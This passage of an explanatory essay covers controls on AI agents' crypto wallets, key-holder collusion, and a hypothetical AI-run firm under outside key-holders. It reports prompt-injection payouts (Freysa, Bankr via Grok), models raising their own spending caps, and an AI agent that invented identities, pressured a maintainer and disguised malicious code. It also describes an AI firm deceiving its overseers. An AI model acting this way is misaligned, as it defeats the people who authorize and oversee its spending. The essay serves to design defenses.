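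Even if a thief stole the key, the policy must have been very broad, because on Moormann's account it let one key move $6.45 million at once. With a daily limit of $200,000, the thief would have needed 33 days' limits to take the same amount, and the owner could have removed the role in the meantime.

### Four ways to give an agent money

Developers in 2026 have several ways to give an AI agent money without giving it control of a whole treasury. Products combine and name them differently, but most resemble one of these:

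| What the agent has | What it can do alone | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own key and a small balance | Spend the whole balance on anything | Nobody can cancel the key, but the owner can stop refilling the wallet |
| A session key with limits | Make any payment within the limits until the key expires | Whoever controls the main wallet |
| One share of a 2-of-3 key | Nothing, unless another holder signs automatically | The other two holders together |
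| Access to a wallet behind a policy engine | Make any payment the policy allows | The account owner or the company that runs the engine |

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent a wallet with a separate key. Algithami's (2026) survey of 317 works, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls signing power a transferable "bearer asset" because whoever has the key controls the money. If the owner kept a copy, they can try to empty the wallet before a misbehaving agent or a thief does. Otherwise, the most they can lose is the wallet's balance, unless the agent can refill it. If a program adds $500 whenever the agent's $500 balance runs low, the agent has access to everything in the account that supplies the refills.

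A session key is a temporary key that a programmable wallet accepts for certain actions. The owner might let it pay three data suppliers up to $50 a day for a week. The agent can make those payments at any hour, and the wallet's contract rejects any others. The owner can cancel the key early with a transaction from the main wallet. But if the main wallet has a 3-of-5 quorum, cancelling may require three people to sign in the middle of the night. As with Drift's proposed pause, it makes sense to let one person suspend the key and require the quorum to restore it.

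In a typical 2-of-3 arrangement, the agent has one key share, a wallet company has another, and the owner keeps the third as a backup. The agent and the company sign routine payments together. If the agent misbehaves, the owner and the company can move the money, or refresh their shares without the agent and delete the old ones. If the owner stores the backup on the computer where the agent runs, the agent may be able to read it and sign alone with two shares.

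A policy engine signs or co-signs any payment that passes the owner's rules. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent wallets of Circle and Coinbase follow this pattern. The agent sends requests to a remote service, the owner sets the spending policy, and a human is supposed to approve any change to it. Circle's customers can set caps per transaction, day, week and month, and list permitted or blocked addresses.

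Both the 2-of-3 wallet and the policy engine can require two signatures for every payment, but an automatic co-signer only checks whether the payment fits a rule. Suppose the rule allows payments of up to $500 to any listed supplier, and the agent receives a false $400 invoice in the name of one of them. The automatic co-signer will sign because the amount and recipient fit the rule, while a person might ask whether anyone had ordered the goods. A company can have small payments signed automatically and send larger ones to a person, as long as the agent can't split a large payment into small ones.

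### Agents talked into paying

Freysa, the AI agent in a public game from November 2024, is an early example of an agent that was persuaded to pay. It controlled a prize fund and had written instructions never to give it away. Players paid a fee for each message, and the fees added to the prize. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced Freysa that the command for sending money was for accepting deposits, and it paid out about $47,000. The player needed no key because only the agent's interpretation of its instructions protected the money.

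The same weakness caused a loss outside a game in early May 2026. Bankr, a trading service that carries out instructions written in ordinary language, creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. It had created one for the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that an attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion tokens worth about $200,000. The attacker later returned about 80% of the money.

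Bankr had previously blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies, but its developers did not carry the block over to the latest version. A wallet that enforced a list of permitted recipients would have stopped the payment regardless of the bot's version, unless the attacker's address was on the list.

Two weeks later Bankr lost money again, and this time the cause is uncertain. On 19 May the company said an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets and promised to repay the owners. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, though some of that may have come from elsewhere.

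Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, said the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr. But the post that The Merkle reproduces shows that he took this explanation from a reply by Bankr's own bot, and a chatbot's account of how it was deceived is weak evidence. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account. Bitcoinist interprets this as suggesting that the attacker had obtained private keys some other way. If so, making the agent more sceptical would not have prevented the attack.

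An agent can also lose money to a seller without receiving any hidden instructions. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a client's money to buy information for financial decisions. In 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, nine models fell for a trap at least once. Repeat charges and prices above the seller's listed ones accounted for 79% of these cases. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks without payment or budget errors.

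Estimated waste ranges from $21.0 to $70.8 per $100, depending on the model. The estimate includes the cost of running the models, the full cost of failed payment tasks, and part of the cost of research answers that missed points, so it is not the share that dishonest sellers took.

A spending cap would not catch most of these traps, because a second charge of two cents is within any reasonable limit. More specific rules could reject a payment that repeats an order number or differs from the seller's published price. These rules protect against a deceived agent only if the co-signer gets the order number and the price from a source other than the agent.

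### What a signed payment permits

A signature can also allow more than the agent's owner approved. The owner may want to pay a certain shop for one order before a deadline, but the blockchain checks only the details that the wallet signed. You et al. call this difference the "authority gap".

Many of the payments they studied use x402, a protocol for charging for web requests. A purchase works as follows:

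1. The agent requests a web page or some data, and the seller's server replies with a price and a payment address.
2. The agent's wallet signs an authorization that contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, a start and end time, and a random one-time number.
3. A facilitator, usually a separate company, submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

USDC's contract checks the signed details and confirms that the one-time number hasn't been used before. In the standard version of x402, the contract doesn't check who submitted the authorization or which order the payment was for.

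The study checked 12 ways of setting up authorization for such a payment against nine kinds of violation, such as paying a different recipient, taking too much or paying after the deadline. Two of the 108 combinations did not need testing. The researchers ran the other 106 on local copies of deployed contract code, with 300 randomly generated purchases each, for a total of 31,800 trials. Every trial matched what the researchers had predicted from the rules. Since all 300 purchases in a combination gave the same result, they advise reading the evidence as 106 checks of the code.

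An unlimited token approval, which lets another party withdraw from the wallet at any time, allowed six of the nine violations, including payment to a different recipient. Standard x402 allowed two: anyone could submit the authorization, and it could be accepted as payment for another order at the same price. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol allowed none, but it handled only 0.5% of the payments in the sample.

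The researchers then examined the 26,653 authorizations that people used on Base between May and November 2026. Anyone who held the signature could redeem 98.7% of them. The holder could not change the recipient or the amount, however, so 98.7% is not the share of payments that someone could have stolen.

The holder can still submit the authorization before the facilitator does, which can make the facilitator's own attempt fail, so the seller may think a paid order is unpaid. The holder can also delay submitting it. Half of the authorizations the researchers could decode had at least 296 seconds left before expiring when someone redeemed them, and 0.6% had more than 30 days.

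Finally, a customer could use one payment for two orders at the same price if the seller checks only the recipient and the amount. When You and colleagues compared payments within 20-second periods, they found that in 40.1% of cases another payment had the same payer, recipient and amount and an overlapping period of validity. A seller can tell such payments apart by recording the one-time number for each order. The researchers measured how often these problems were possible and did not observe anyone exploiting them. Of the decoded payments, 99% were below one dollar.

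Wallets could close the second gap without a new smart contract by computing the one-time number from the details of the order, so that the seller can check it. Restricting who can submit the payment usually requires a smart contract between the wallet and the seller. The researchers' version adds about $0.00018 to the cost of each payment. When they tested it with the wallet MetaMask, the approval screen showed the intermediate contract's address instead of the seller's, so a person asked to approve the payment would have trouble confirming where the money was going, which is how Bybit's key-holders got into difficulty.

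Some signed permissions are more dangerous than a standard x402 payment. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a "permit" that names the right seller, amount and deadline. But the deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit. Submitting it creates an allowance that lasts until someone spends or cancels it. A thief who steals the seller's key a month later can therefore send the $25 to any address.

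Ordinary checks can miss permissions that allow a forbidden transfer. The researchers generated 1,680 such signed permissions, and 265 passed both a check of the displayed details and a list of permitted addresses. A simulation of the intended payment accepted 840, partly because creating an allowance does not change any balance. The researchers' checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted all 450 legitimate permissions. Because they had written both the checker and the attacks, they also used a program that composed attacks by itself. A policy engine that only adds up payments would miss these permissions too, like the delegation at Binance.

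### How much can leave before someone notices

A spending cap lets the owner calculate the largest possible loss in advance. The loss cannot exceed the cap multiplied by the number of periods in which a thief can use it. With a cap of $200,000 a day and five days until someone detects the theft and revokes access, that is

5 × $200,000 = $1 million.

This result depends on how the wallet counts days and recipients. If the limit resets at midnight, a thief who starts just before midnight can use six daily limits in five days, so the checker by You et al. counts every period that the time window touches. A cap that applies separately to each recipient is a bigger problem, because the thief can create more addresses.

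| Limit | Largest loss in five days |
|---|---|
| $200,000 a day in total | $1 million |
| $200,000 a day in total, with the theft starting just before a midnight reset | $1.2 million |
| $200,000 a day for each recipient, with ten recipients | $10 million |
| $200,000 a day in total, and $500,000 before the key-holders must renew the budget | $500,000 |

A list of permitted recipients helps only if the agent can't add to it. Similarly, separate spending caps help only if the agent can't add more agents or session keys. Ten keys with separate caps can spend ten times as much as one, so the limit on the whole wallet is the one that matters.

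The agent must also be unable to change the cap. When Breckenridge and colleagues gave ten frontier models a task requiring a payment above the cap on a Circle wallet, nine raised the cap themselves in at least one run. The researchers conclude that human approval must come from a trusted device outside the agent's control, and that the service must be able to verify that it did. Without this, the calculation gives the loss only for an agent that respects the cap.

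Trades need another limit, because a wallet can lose money without paying anyone directly, as the victims of SquidRouterModule did. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) proposes a rule that compares the value leaving the wallet with the value coming back, and limits the unexplained loss to a set percentage of the amount traded plus a small fixed sum. With a limit of 1% plus $5, a $10,000 trade could lose at most $105 to fees and price changes. A purchase of worthless tokens would fail this test, and a separate rule would reject any token without a known price.

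Small losses can still add up, so the proposal also sets a total budget for the session. With a budget of $1,000, the agent could make nine trades that each lost the full $105, but the wallet would reject the tenth.

Detection within five days is harder to guarantee than the cap. Sky Mavis took six days to notice the Ronin theft, and a patient thief can also stay well below the cap. If an agent normally spends $150,000 a day, an extra $20,000 a day may go unnoticed, and after 50 days it would add up to the same $1 million.

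A total budget limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft, because the wallet stops paying once the budget runs out. The owner has to choose how often the key-holders must renew it. An agent that legitimately used its full $200,000 a day would spend a $500,000 budget in two and a half days, so the quorum would have to meet about three times a week.

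## Collusion among key-holders: what cryptography can deter

A spending cap limits what an agent or a thief can take alone. Payments above the cap require a quorum of t key-holders, and any t who agree can make them, whatever their reasons. No signature scheme can prevent this, because a scheme that rejected t willing key-holders would also reject honest payments. Designers can still make collusion harder to arrange and more likely to be discovered.

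### The price of a quorum

Suppose a briber wants three signatures from a 3-of-5 quorum that guards $100 million. A key-holder who sells a signature loses L if someone can prove it, counting any deposit, future earnings and the cost of a prosecution. If the probability of that is π, a key-holder who cares only about money will sell for slightly more than π × L. The briber needs t of them, so the quorum costs about

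t × π × L.

With t = 3, π = 0.5 and L = $5 million, the price is $7.5 million, less than a tenth of the treasury.

| Change | t | π | L | Price of a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.5 | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| More signatures | 5 | 0.5 | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| Certain exposure | 3 | 1 | $5 million | $15 million |
| Larger penalty | 3 | 0.5 | $20 million | $30 million |
| All three changes | 5 | 1 | $20 million | $100 million |

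Only the last row matches the treasury's value, and few owners could achieve it. Few people have $20 million to lose, and an AI system that holds a key may have nothing to lose. A large penalty also discourages honest people from holding keys if it applies to mistakes. Someone with a 2% chance each year of approving a false transaction would want at least $400,000 a year to accept a $20 million penalty for doing so.

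Anonymous operators cost even less to bribe. If Chainflip's validators had stood to lose only their deposits of about $10,000 each, bribing 100 of them would have cost at most $1 million, a small fraction of what the vaults held.

Raising the threshold helps more than the table shows, because every extra colluder is another person who might talk. If each has an independent 10% chance of giving the others away, the chance of exposure is 27% with three colluders and 41% with five. At L = $5 million, going from three to five raises the price from about $4.1 million to $10.2 million.

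A briber will start with the cheapest key-holders. If the five would lose $1 million, $2 million, $5 million, $8 million and $9 million, the average is still $5 million, but bribing the first three costs only $4 million at π = 0.5. Adding key-holders without raising the threshold gives the briber more people to choose from. But some people will refuse any sum, and any offer may be reported. If 30% of key-holders would report an offer, a briber could approach three without a report only 34% of the time.

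A briber and the signers don't need to trust each other over payment, because a single blockchain transaction can send the treasury to the briber and a bribe to each signer, and either all of these transfers happen or none do. An AI-run organization could therefore bribe its key-holders with the money that their signatures release. The payments would appear on the ledger, but the signers could receive them at new addresses.

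The owner can also make a quorum less valuable to a briber. If the earlier cap of $200,000 a day applied to every payment, three signatures could move only $1 million in five days, and a bribe of $7.5 million would make no sense. This works only if the same three signatures can't quickly lift the limit.

### Identifying the signers

After a corrupt payment, a plain threshold signature doesn't show an investigator which keys signed, as a multisig would. If three of five key-holders must sign, there are ten possible groups of signers, and each key-holder belongs to six of them. Based on the signature alone, each key-holder therefore has a 60% chance of having signed, which is too weak a basis for taking anyone's deposit. Punishing all five would give them a reason to watch one another, but at least two of them might be innocent.

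Even a multisig's record shows only which keys signed, not why their holders signed. At Bybit, the ledger identified three key-holders whom the thieves had deceived. A contract that automatically took the deposit of anyone who signed a bad payment would have punished them too, without helping them see the real transaction. Penalties deter knowing misuse, but someone must still investigate whether the signers knew what they were approving.

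An owner may nevertheless want to hide the quorum from outsiders, because a visible one shows an attacker how many key-holders to corrupt and which ones are active. In 2022 Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, proposed a scheme that hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a separate tracing key identify them. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Each key-holder has a complete key pair, and t of them jointly make a signature that depends on exactly which keys took part.
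2. A "combiner" collects their contributions and encrypts the identifying part, so that only the tracing key can open it.
3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted part belongs to a valid signature by t permitted key-holders.
4. Anyone can check the proof, and the tracer opens the encrypted part only after a suspicious payment.

The toy arithmetic from the section on FROST shows how tracing works. Let three holders have the private keys 3, 6 and 9, which give the public keys 8, 18 and 6. Holders 1 and 3 sign with nonces that add up to 5, so R = 2⁵ → 9, and the challenge is 4. Their response is z = 5 + 4 × (3 + 9) = 53 → 9, and the combiner encrypts 2⁹ → 6. The tracer decrypts the 6 and tries each pair of public keys:

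- Holders 1 and 2: 9 × (8 × 18)⁴ → 3
- Holders 1 and 3: 9 × (8 × 6)⁴ → 6
- Holders 2 and 3: 9 × (18 × 6)⁴ → 12

Only holders 1 and 3 match. Trying every group is easy for a 3-of-5 quorum but infeasible for a 100-of-150 quorum, so the full scheme also encrypts a yes-or-no entry for each key-holder.

A simple log of signers would be much weaker. Boneh and Komlo point out that a corrupt quorum could persuade the combiner not to record a payment, or delete the record later. In their scheme, every valid signature contains evidence of who signed it. The security proof also shows that corrupt signers cannot make a signature that traces to an honest key-holder, even if they have the tracing key and the combiner's key.

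| | Multisig | Plain threshold signature | Private accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can identify the signing keys | Anyone | Nobody, from the signature alone | Whoever has the tracing key |
| Whether the public can see the threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Approximate signature size for 3-of-5 | 192 bytes | 64 bytes | 770 bytes |
| Whether Bitcoin accepts it | Yes | Yes | No |

Assuming Schnorr signatures and 32 bytes for each number or curve point, a signature in the basic version of the private scheme would take almost 15 kilobytes with 150 key-holders. A compressed version is up to about 40 times shorter, but the tracer then has to do roughly a million operations for each batch of 40 key-holders. Bitcoin accepts only its own signature formats, but a vault program on Ethereum could in principle check the longer signatures for a higher fee.

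Someone also has to hold the tracing key. Boneh and Komlo suggest that the organization that owns the assets could hold it, which makes sense for a company that wants to supervise its trustees. An AI-run organization should not hold it, because it would learn which outside key-holders approve its payments and could concentrate on them. A regulator or auditor would be a better choice. But if one person holds the key, a briber can pay for that person's silence too, which lowers the key-holders' π.

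Several independent parties could instead hold shares of the tracing key, which the original paper allows. Later designs also try to restrain the tracer. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a decentralized version. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds hidden witnesses to tracing, on the ground that the original scheme left it unrestrained.

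Accountable threshold signatures long had no way to refresh shares while keeping the same public key, as ordinary threshold signatures can. In *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem constructed the first accountable schemes that allow this.

### Tracing a share that someone has sold

A briber can also collect shares one at a time before moving any assets. One share of a 3-of-5 key can't authorize a transfer, and its sale leaves no trace on the ledger. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) addresses this case, in which fewer servers than the threshold offer their shares for sale. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced the idea of traceable secret sharing in 2021.

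A careful seller would keep the share hidden from the buyer. Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* describes the model that Boneh and colleagues use, in which the sellers put f shares inside a program called a reconstruction box. The buyer enters another t − f shares, and the box returns the secret. An owner who gets hold of the box can work out whose shares are inside without opening it.

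Shamir's scheme makes this possible because the weight on each share depends on who else takes part. Take the earlier 2-of-3 example, with the secret 7 and the shares 10, 2 and 5. Suppose one of holders 2 and 3 has sold a share inside a box. The owner tests it in three steps:

1. The owner enters holder 1's true share, 10, and the box returns 7.
2. The owner raises the entry by 1, which makes it 0 modulo 11.
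3. If the box contains holder 2's share, the answer rises by 2, to 9. If it contains holder 3's share, the answer rises by 7, to 14 → 3.

The changes are 2 and 7 because those are holder 1's weights when paired with holder 2 and with holder 3, respectively. This toy test would not convince a court, since an owner who knows the whole line could have built the box to incriminate someone. A usable scheme must also produce evidence that the owner could not have forged.

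Tracing requires the owner to obtain the box and query it. A private buyer has no reason to show it to anyone, and a box that stores earlier queries might detect a test and stop answering. If t holders sell together, they can put the whole key in the box, which will then answer without using any weights. Tracing is therefore more useful against an open market in shares, where an investigator can pose as a buyer, than against three directors who already know one another. If a share was stolen, tracing identifies its holder rather than the thief, so a trace at Chainflip would have led to the victims.

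These schemes have become much more efficient. According to Hoffmann, each share in the 2021 construction grew with the square of the secret's size, which means tens of thousands of bits for a 256-bit key, and the 2024 schemes were the first practical ones. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier schemes assume all the shares are valid, and propose a version that can verify them.

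Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) extend tracing to rules more complicated than t-of-n, such as "the auditor and any two directors". One of their constructions needs only one-way functions, a basic cryptographic tool. The other also needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for a wallet. Farràs and Guiot (2026) continue this work in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*. The work still consists more of definitions and proofs than of products.

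### Rewarding a colluder who talks

Tracing depends on an outsider finding evidence. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, give the colluders themselves a way to produce it. Their scheme protects a secret that should stay sealed until an agreed date, and it works as follows:

1. The owner chooses a smart contract to act as the judge.
2. Every share-holder pays a deposit into the contract.
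3. The owner then distributes the shares.
4. If someone proves before the agreed date that a share-holder took part in an early reconstruction, the contract confiscates that person's deposit. It can give part of the money to the informer.

Collusion is difficult to prove. The owner could sign each share, so that a colluder could show the judge a signed share received from someone else. But colluders could remove the signatures before exchanging shares. They could also use MPC to compute the secret without seeing one another's shares, which would leave them with no evidence to show. An owner who had kept copies of the signed shares could also frame an honest holder.

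The scheme avoids this by requiring a very large number of hashes to recover the secret. One computer can compute these quickly, but Dziembowski and colleagues assume that a group using MPC cannot, because computing each hash jointly takes far more work. At least one colluder must therefore do the hashing on their own machine, and that machine's record of the inputs serves as the proof. A holder cannot get such a record without cheating, and even an owner who conspires with all the other holders cannot frame one who stayed honest.

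If MPC becomes much faster, colluders may be able to do the hashing together and leave no record. The scheme also offers no protection if one party controls t shares, as would have been the case with Multichain's cloud account, because that party has nobody to betray. Honest participants must also compute some hashes jointly when the owner distributes the shares. At a common security setting of 128, a 5-of-5 scheme needs 128 joint hashes and a 3-of-5 scheme needs 3,200.

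Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) removed this burden from honest participants. Their version also remains secure even if the colluders use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract of their own, to reconstruct the secret. Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, also try to deter collusion in a scheme whose participants can verify their shares.

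These methods don't suit an everyday wallet very well. Honest key-holders in FROST sign without reconstructing the key, and a corrupt quorum can do the same. Shares that no group could use without heavy hashing would also prevent honest key-holders from signing jointly. Snitching seems better suited to an emergency key like Liquid's, which nobody should use until a date or event that the contract can recognize. After that, the key-holders may lawfully reconstruct the key, so a proof that they did so is no longer evidence of collusion.

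Colluders can counter a reward for informers by writing a contract of their own. Each pays a second deposit into it, and the contract destroys the money if anyone informs. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies this "smart collusion" and proves that no system of rewards can deter every such group, even if informers stay anonymous and their proofs identify every colluder. For any reward, a large enough second deposit makes silence the better choice.

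The second deposit has to be large, however. Suppose each key-holder has deposited $5 million and three of them collude. An informer could receive the other two's deposits, $10 million in all, so each colluder must risk more than $10 million to make the promise of silence credible. Kelkar and colleagues show that, in general, a deposit of D can withstand second deposits of up to roughly (t − 1) × D from each colluder, and that no design can do much better.

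A rich briber could fund this instead of asking colluders for money, by promising each of them $11 million and locking it in a contract that pays only if nobody has informed by the end of the year. Buying three key-holders would then cost $33 million, which is over four times the $7.5 million in the first example but still only a third of the treasury. The honest side also has costs, because five deposits of $5 million tie up $25 million. If that money could otherwise earn 5%, they lose $1.25 million a year.

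The informer's reward should therefore remain available for a long time. If the proof stays valid and the deposits stay in place after the briber's contract has paid out, a colluder can collect the bribe and then inform. Kelkar and colleagues find a similar effect when a client pays a group of servers for a service outside the official record. If the servers' deposits stay in place indefinitely, the client's second deposit must too, and this permanent cost may cancel the benefit of cheating.

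### Renting out a key

A briber and a key-holder can also replace trust with hardware. In key encumbrance, a key-holder puts a key under the control of a program that lets someone else use it on fixed terms. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a wallet platform to show how fragile the usual assumption is that one person or organization controls each private key. A rental might go as follows:

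1. The key-holder creates or loads the key inside a trusted execution environment, such as the Intel TDX feature that NEAR's signing network uses.
2. A program there sets the terms, such as one signature on any transaction from a certain wallet, for $2 million, before Friday.
3. The renter checks the processor's attestation to confirm that this program is running.
4. The renter pays and submits a transaction, and the program signs it without asking the key-holder again.

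A joint computation can replace the protected processor, with several machines enforcing the terms.

Renting out keys this way weakens several of the deterrents above. The key-holder can't take the money and then refuse to sign, so the briber needs no threats or personal ties. Three key-holders could each rent out a key without knowing about the other two, and an informer could then expose only one of them. In the bribery model, π falls and so does the price. A multisig would still show which three keys signed, but each holder could blame a hacker.

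Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023), in *Complete Knowledge*, propose that a key-holder prove they know the key outright and can use it as they like. One method relies on the same assumption as snitching. The verifier demands a huge number of hashes involving the key within a short time, which is feasible for someone who can load the key onto their own fast hardware but not for someone who can use it only through a joint computation or a restrictive program. The researchers built a prototype in which a smart contract checks the proof.

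The proof shows that the key-holder has the key, but not that nobody else does. A key-holder could pass the test and then load a copy into a rental program. The test does undermine rentals that depend on exclusive control, such as a promise never to approve a cancellation, because the key-holder could break the promise with their own copy. It does little against the sale of a single signature, since the briber doesn't care who else can sign.

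The test also conflicts with secure key storage. If an HSM blocks a key's export, the key is, in a sense, already encumbered, and its owner could not load it onto hashing hardware to pass the test. Allowing the export would expose the key to the kind of theft that Chainflip suffered. For keys in HSMs, an auditor would have to inspect the device's rules instead.

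## An AI-run organization under a quorum of outside key-holders

Deposits, tracing and rewards for informers deter key-holders who know they are doing wrong. An AI-run organization may not need dishonest key-holders to move assets improperly, because it can deceive honest ones by writing the requests, the evidence and much of the correspondence they rely on. Testers can use an invented firm to check whether a quorum resists this deception.

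### The firm and its vault

AI systems run a company that sells bookkeeping software to small businesses. People own the shares, but the AI systems set prices, hire contractors and propose all spending. The firm has $50 million, mostly in dollar-pegged tokens. It earns $1.2 million a month and spends $1 million. It can spend up to $500,000 freely from an operating wallet. The rest of the money, and all new income, goes into a multisig vault that requires signatures from three of five outside key-holders.

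Much smaller companies already work a little like this. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes Kubrio, a children's education platform whose founder is its only employee. An AI agent checks the company's account each morning. The founder plans to let it pay contractors, but he will still approve every payment himself.

The invented firm's vault makes a payment in four steps:

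1. The firm proposes the payment with its own key, which does not count towards the three.
2. Three key-holders sign.
3. The vault waits three days, during which any two key-holders can cancel.
4. The vault pays.

Refills of the operating wallet need three signatures but are exempt from the waiting period. The vault's code allows at most two refills a month, of up to $500,000 each. Without a proposal from the firm, the key-holders can send the money only to a licensed custodian named in the code, so they cannot pay themselves.

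| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | Five people with separate employers, machines and suppliers |
| Who appoints them? | The shareholders choose two; an accountancy body, a bar association and an arbitration centre choose one each |
| Who removes them? | The body that appointed them, for a stated reason |
| Who pays them? | A trustee, from five years' fees that the firm deposits at the start |
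| Who informs them? | Banks, customers and suppliers, as well as the firm |
| Who controls the software? | Each key-holder chooses their own; nobody can change the vault's code |
| Who controls recovery? | The custodian, after 180 days without three signatures |

No employer, cloud account or supplier gives access to more than one key, so the effective threshold is three by the counting test used for Ronin and Multichain. The right to cancel raises it to four if the other two key-holders notice a bad payment in time. If each key-holder has an independent 5% risk of being captured, as assumed earlier, the firm would have a 0.12% chance of capturing at least three and a 0.003% chance of capturing at least four. But the firm would look for ways to affect several key-holders at once.

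### A request for $12 million

The firm asks for $12 million to prepay two years of computing from a new data-centre company that it secretly controls. It attaches a contract, competing quotes and a forecast of demand. In an ordinary company, several departments would have prepared these papers, and one of them might have noticed a problem. Here, the papers agree with one another because one system wrote them all. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

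The firm would probably also argue its case well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), mainly by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, though the debaters had researched the issues for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% for different groups of human persuaders.

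In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

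The key-holders therefore accept only a one-page request and answers of up to 50 words. They spend their time on the few facts that matter, such as who owns the data centre and what its competitors charge. The firm could still sway them within the word limit, since AI held to human length and speed still moved opinions nearly ten points further than a neutral chat did.

These experiments only partly resemble the key-holders' situation. Survey participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, while a professional key-holder who approves a false $12 million payment may lose a career. But the participants were talking to strangers, whereas the firm would correspond with the same five people for years, and Drift's attackers needed only six months to win people's trust.

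The three-day wait gives the key-holders time to check the request, but they may be just as persuaded when it ends. AI's effect on opinions did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but researchers measured the drop five to ten months later.

### Invented witnesses

A key-holder who phones the data centre may reach someone the firm controls. AI agents have already invented people to get an approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

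In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Mistakes in the setup also led some agents to believe they could not solve the exercise by permitted means. AISI could not tell when the agent knew its targets were real.

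A later review by AISI and Anthropic makes simple confusion a less convincing explanation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model kept trying even after testers told it that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The choice of model to run a firm could therefore matter as much as the design of its vault.

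The maintainer's position was much like a key-holder's, and AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The vault's code is a technical barrier, but what the three people sign still depends on their vigilance.

For any request above $1 million, the trustee draws two key-holders by lot to investigate separately. They find the supplier through a company register, not contact details from the firm, and they visit it or send someone they trust. They also see the firm's bank and customer accounts directly. The five key-holders do not share an analyst, because a false report from that analyst could mislead all of them, as the altered web page misled the signers at Bybit.

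These checks would probably expose a shell company, but they might not expose a real data centre whose manager had agreed to charge $12 million for $9 million worth of computing and share the difference. Detecting that would require comparing other suppliers' prices, which is hard for large custom contracts.

### Tired key-holders

Without lying, the firm could send the key-holders so many requests that nobody reads them properly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool that can ask permission before it runs a command, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

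Most of the requests are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. To measure carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used this study to promote an automatic checker, and the testers were not risking their own projects, but the decline within a session is still a useful warning. If three key-holders independently refused bad requests at these rates, and any one refusal raised the alarm, they would catch 43% of bad requests when fresh and 14% when tired.

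Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude proposes. They may dislike a plan rather than see any danger in it, but they are evidently reading it. The vault therefore accepts only four requests a month, two for refills and two that must each cover a whole project. The firm cannot have a request considered sooner by claiming an emergency. It pays urgent bills from its operating wallet, which holds enough for about 15 days.

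Tired people also look for ways to avoid being asked for approval. At some point, 62% of Claude Code's users have turned off its requests or told it not to ask again about a type of command. A key-holder could similarly have a program sign every refill, so the firm's contract with the key-holders forbids automatic signing.

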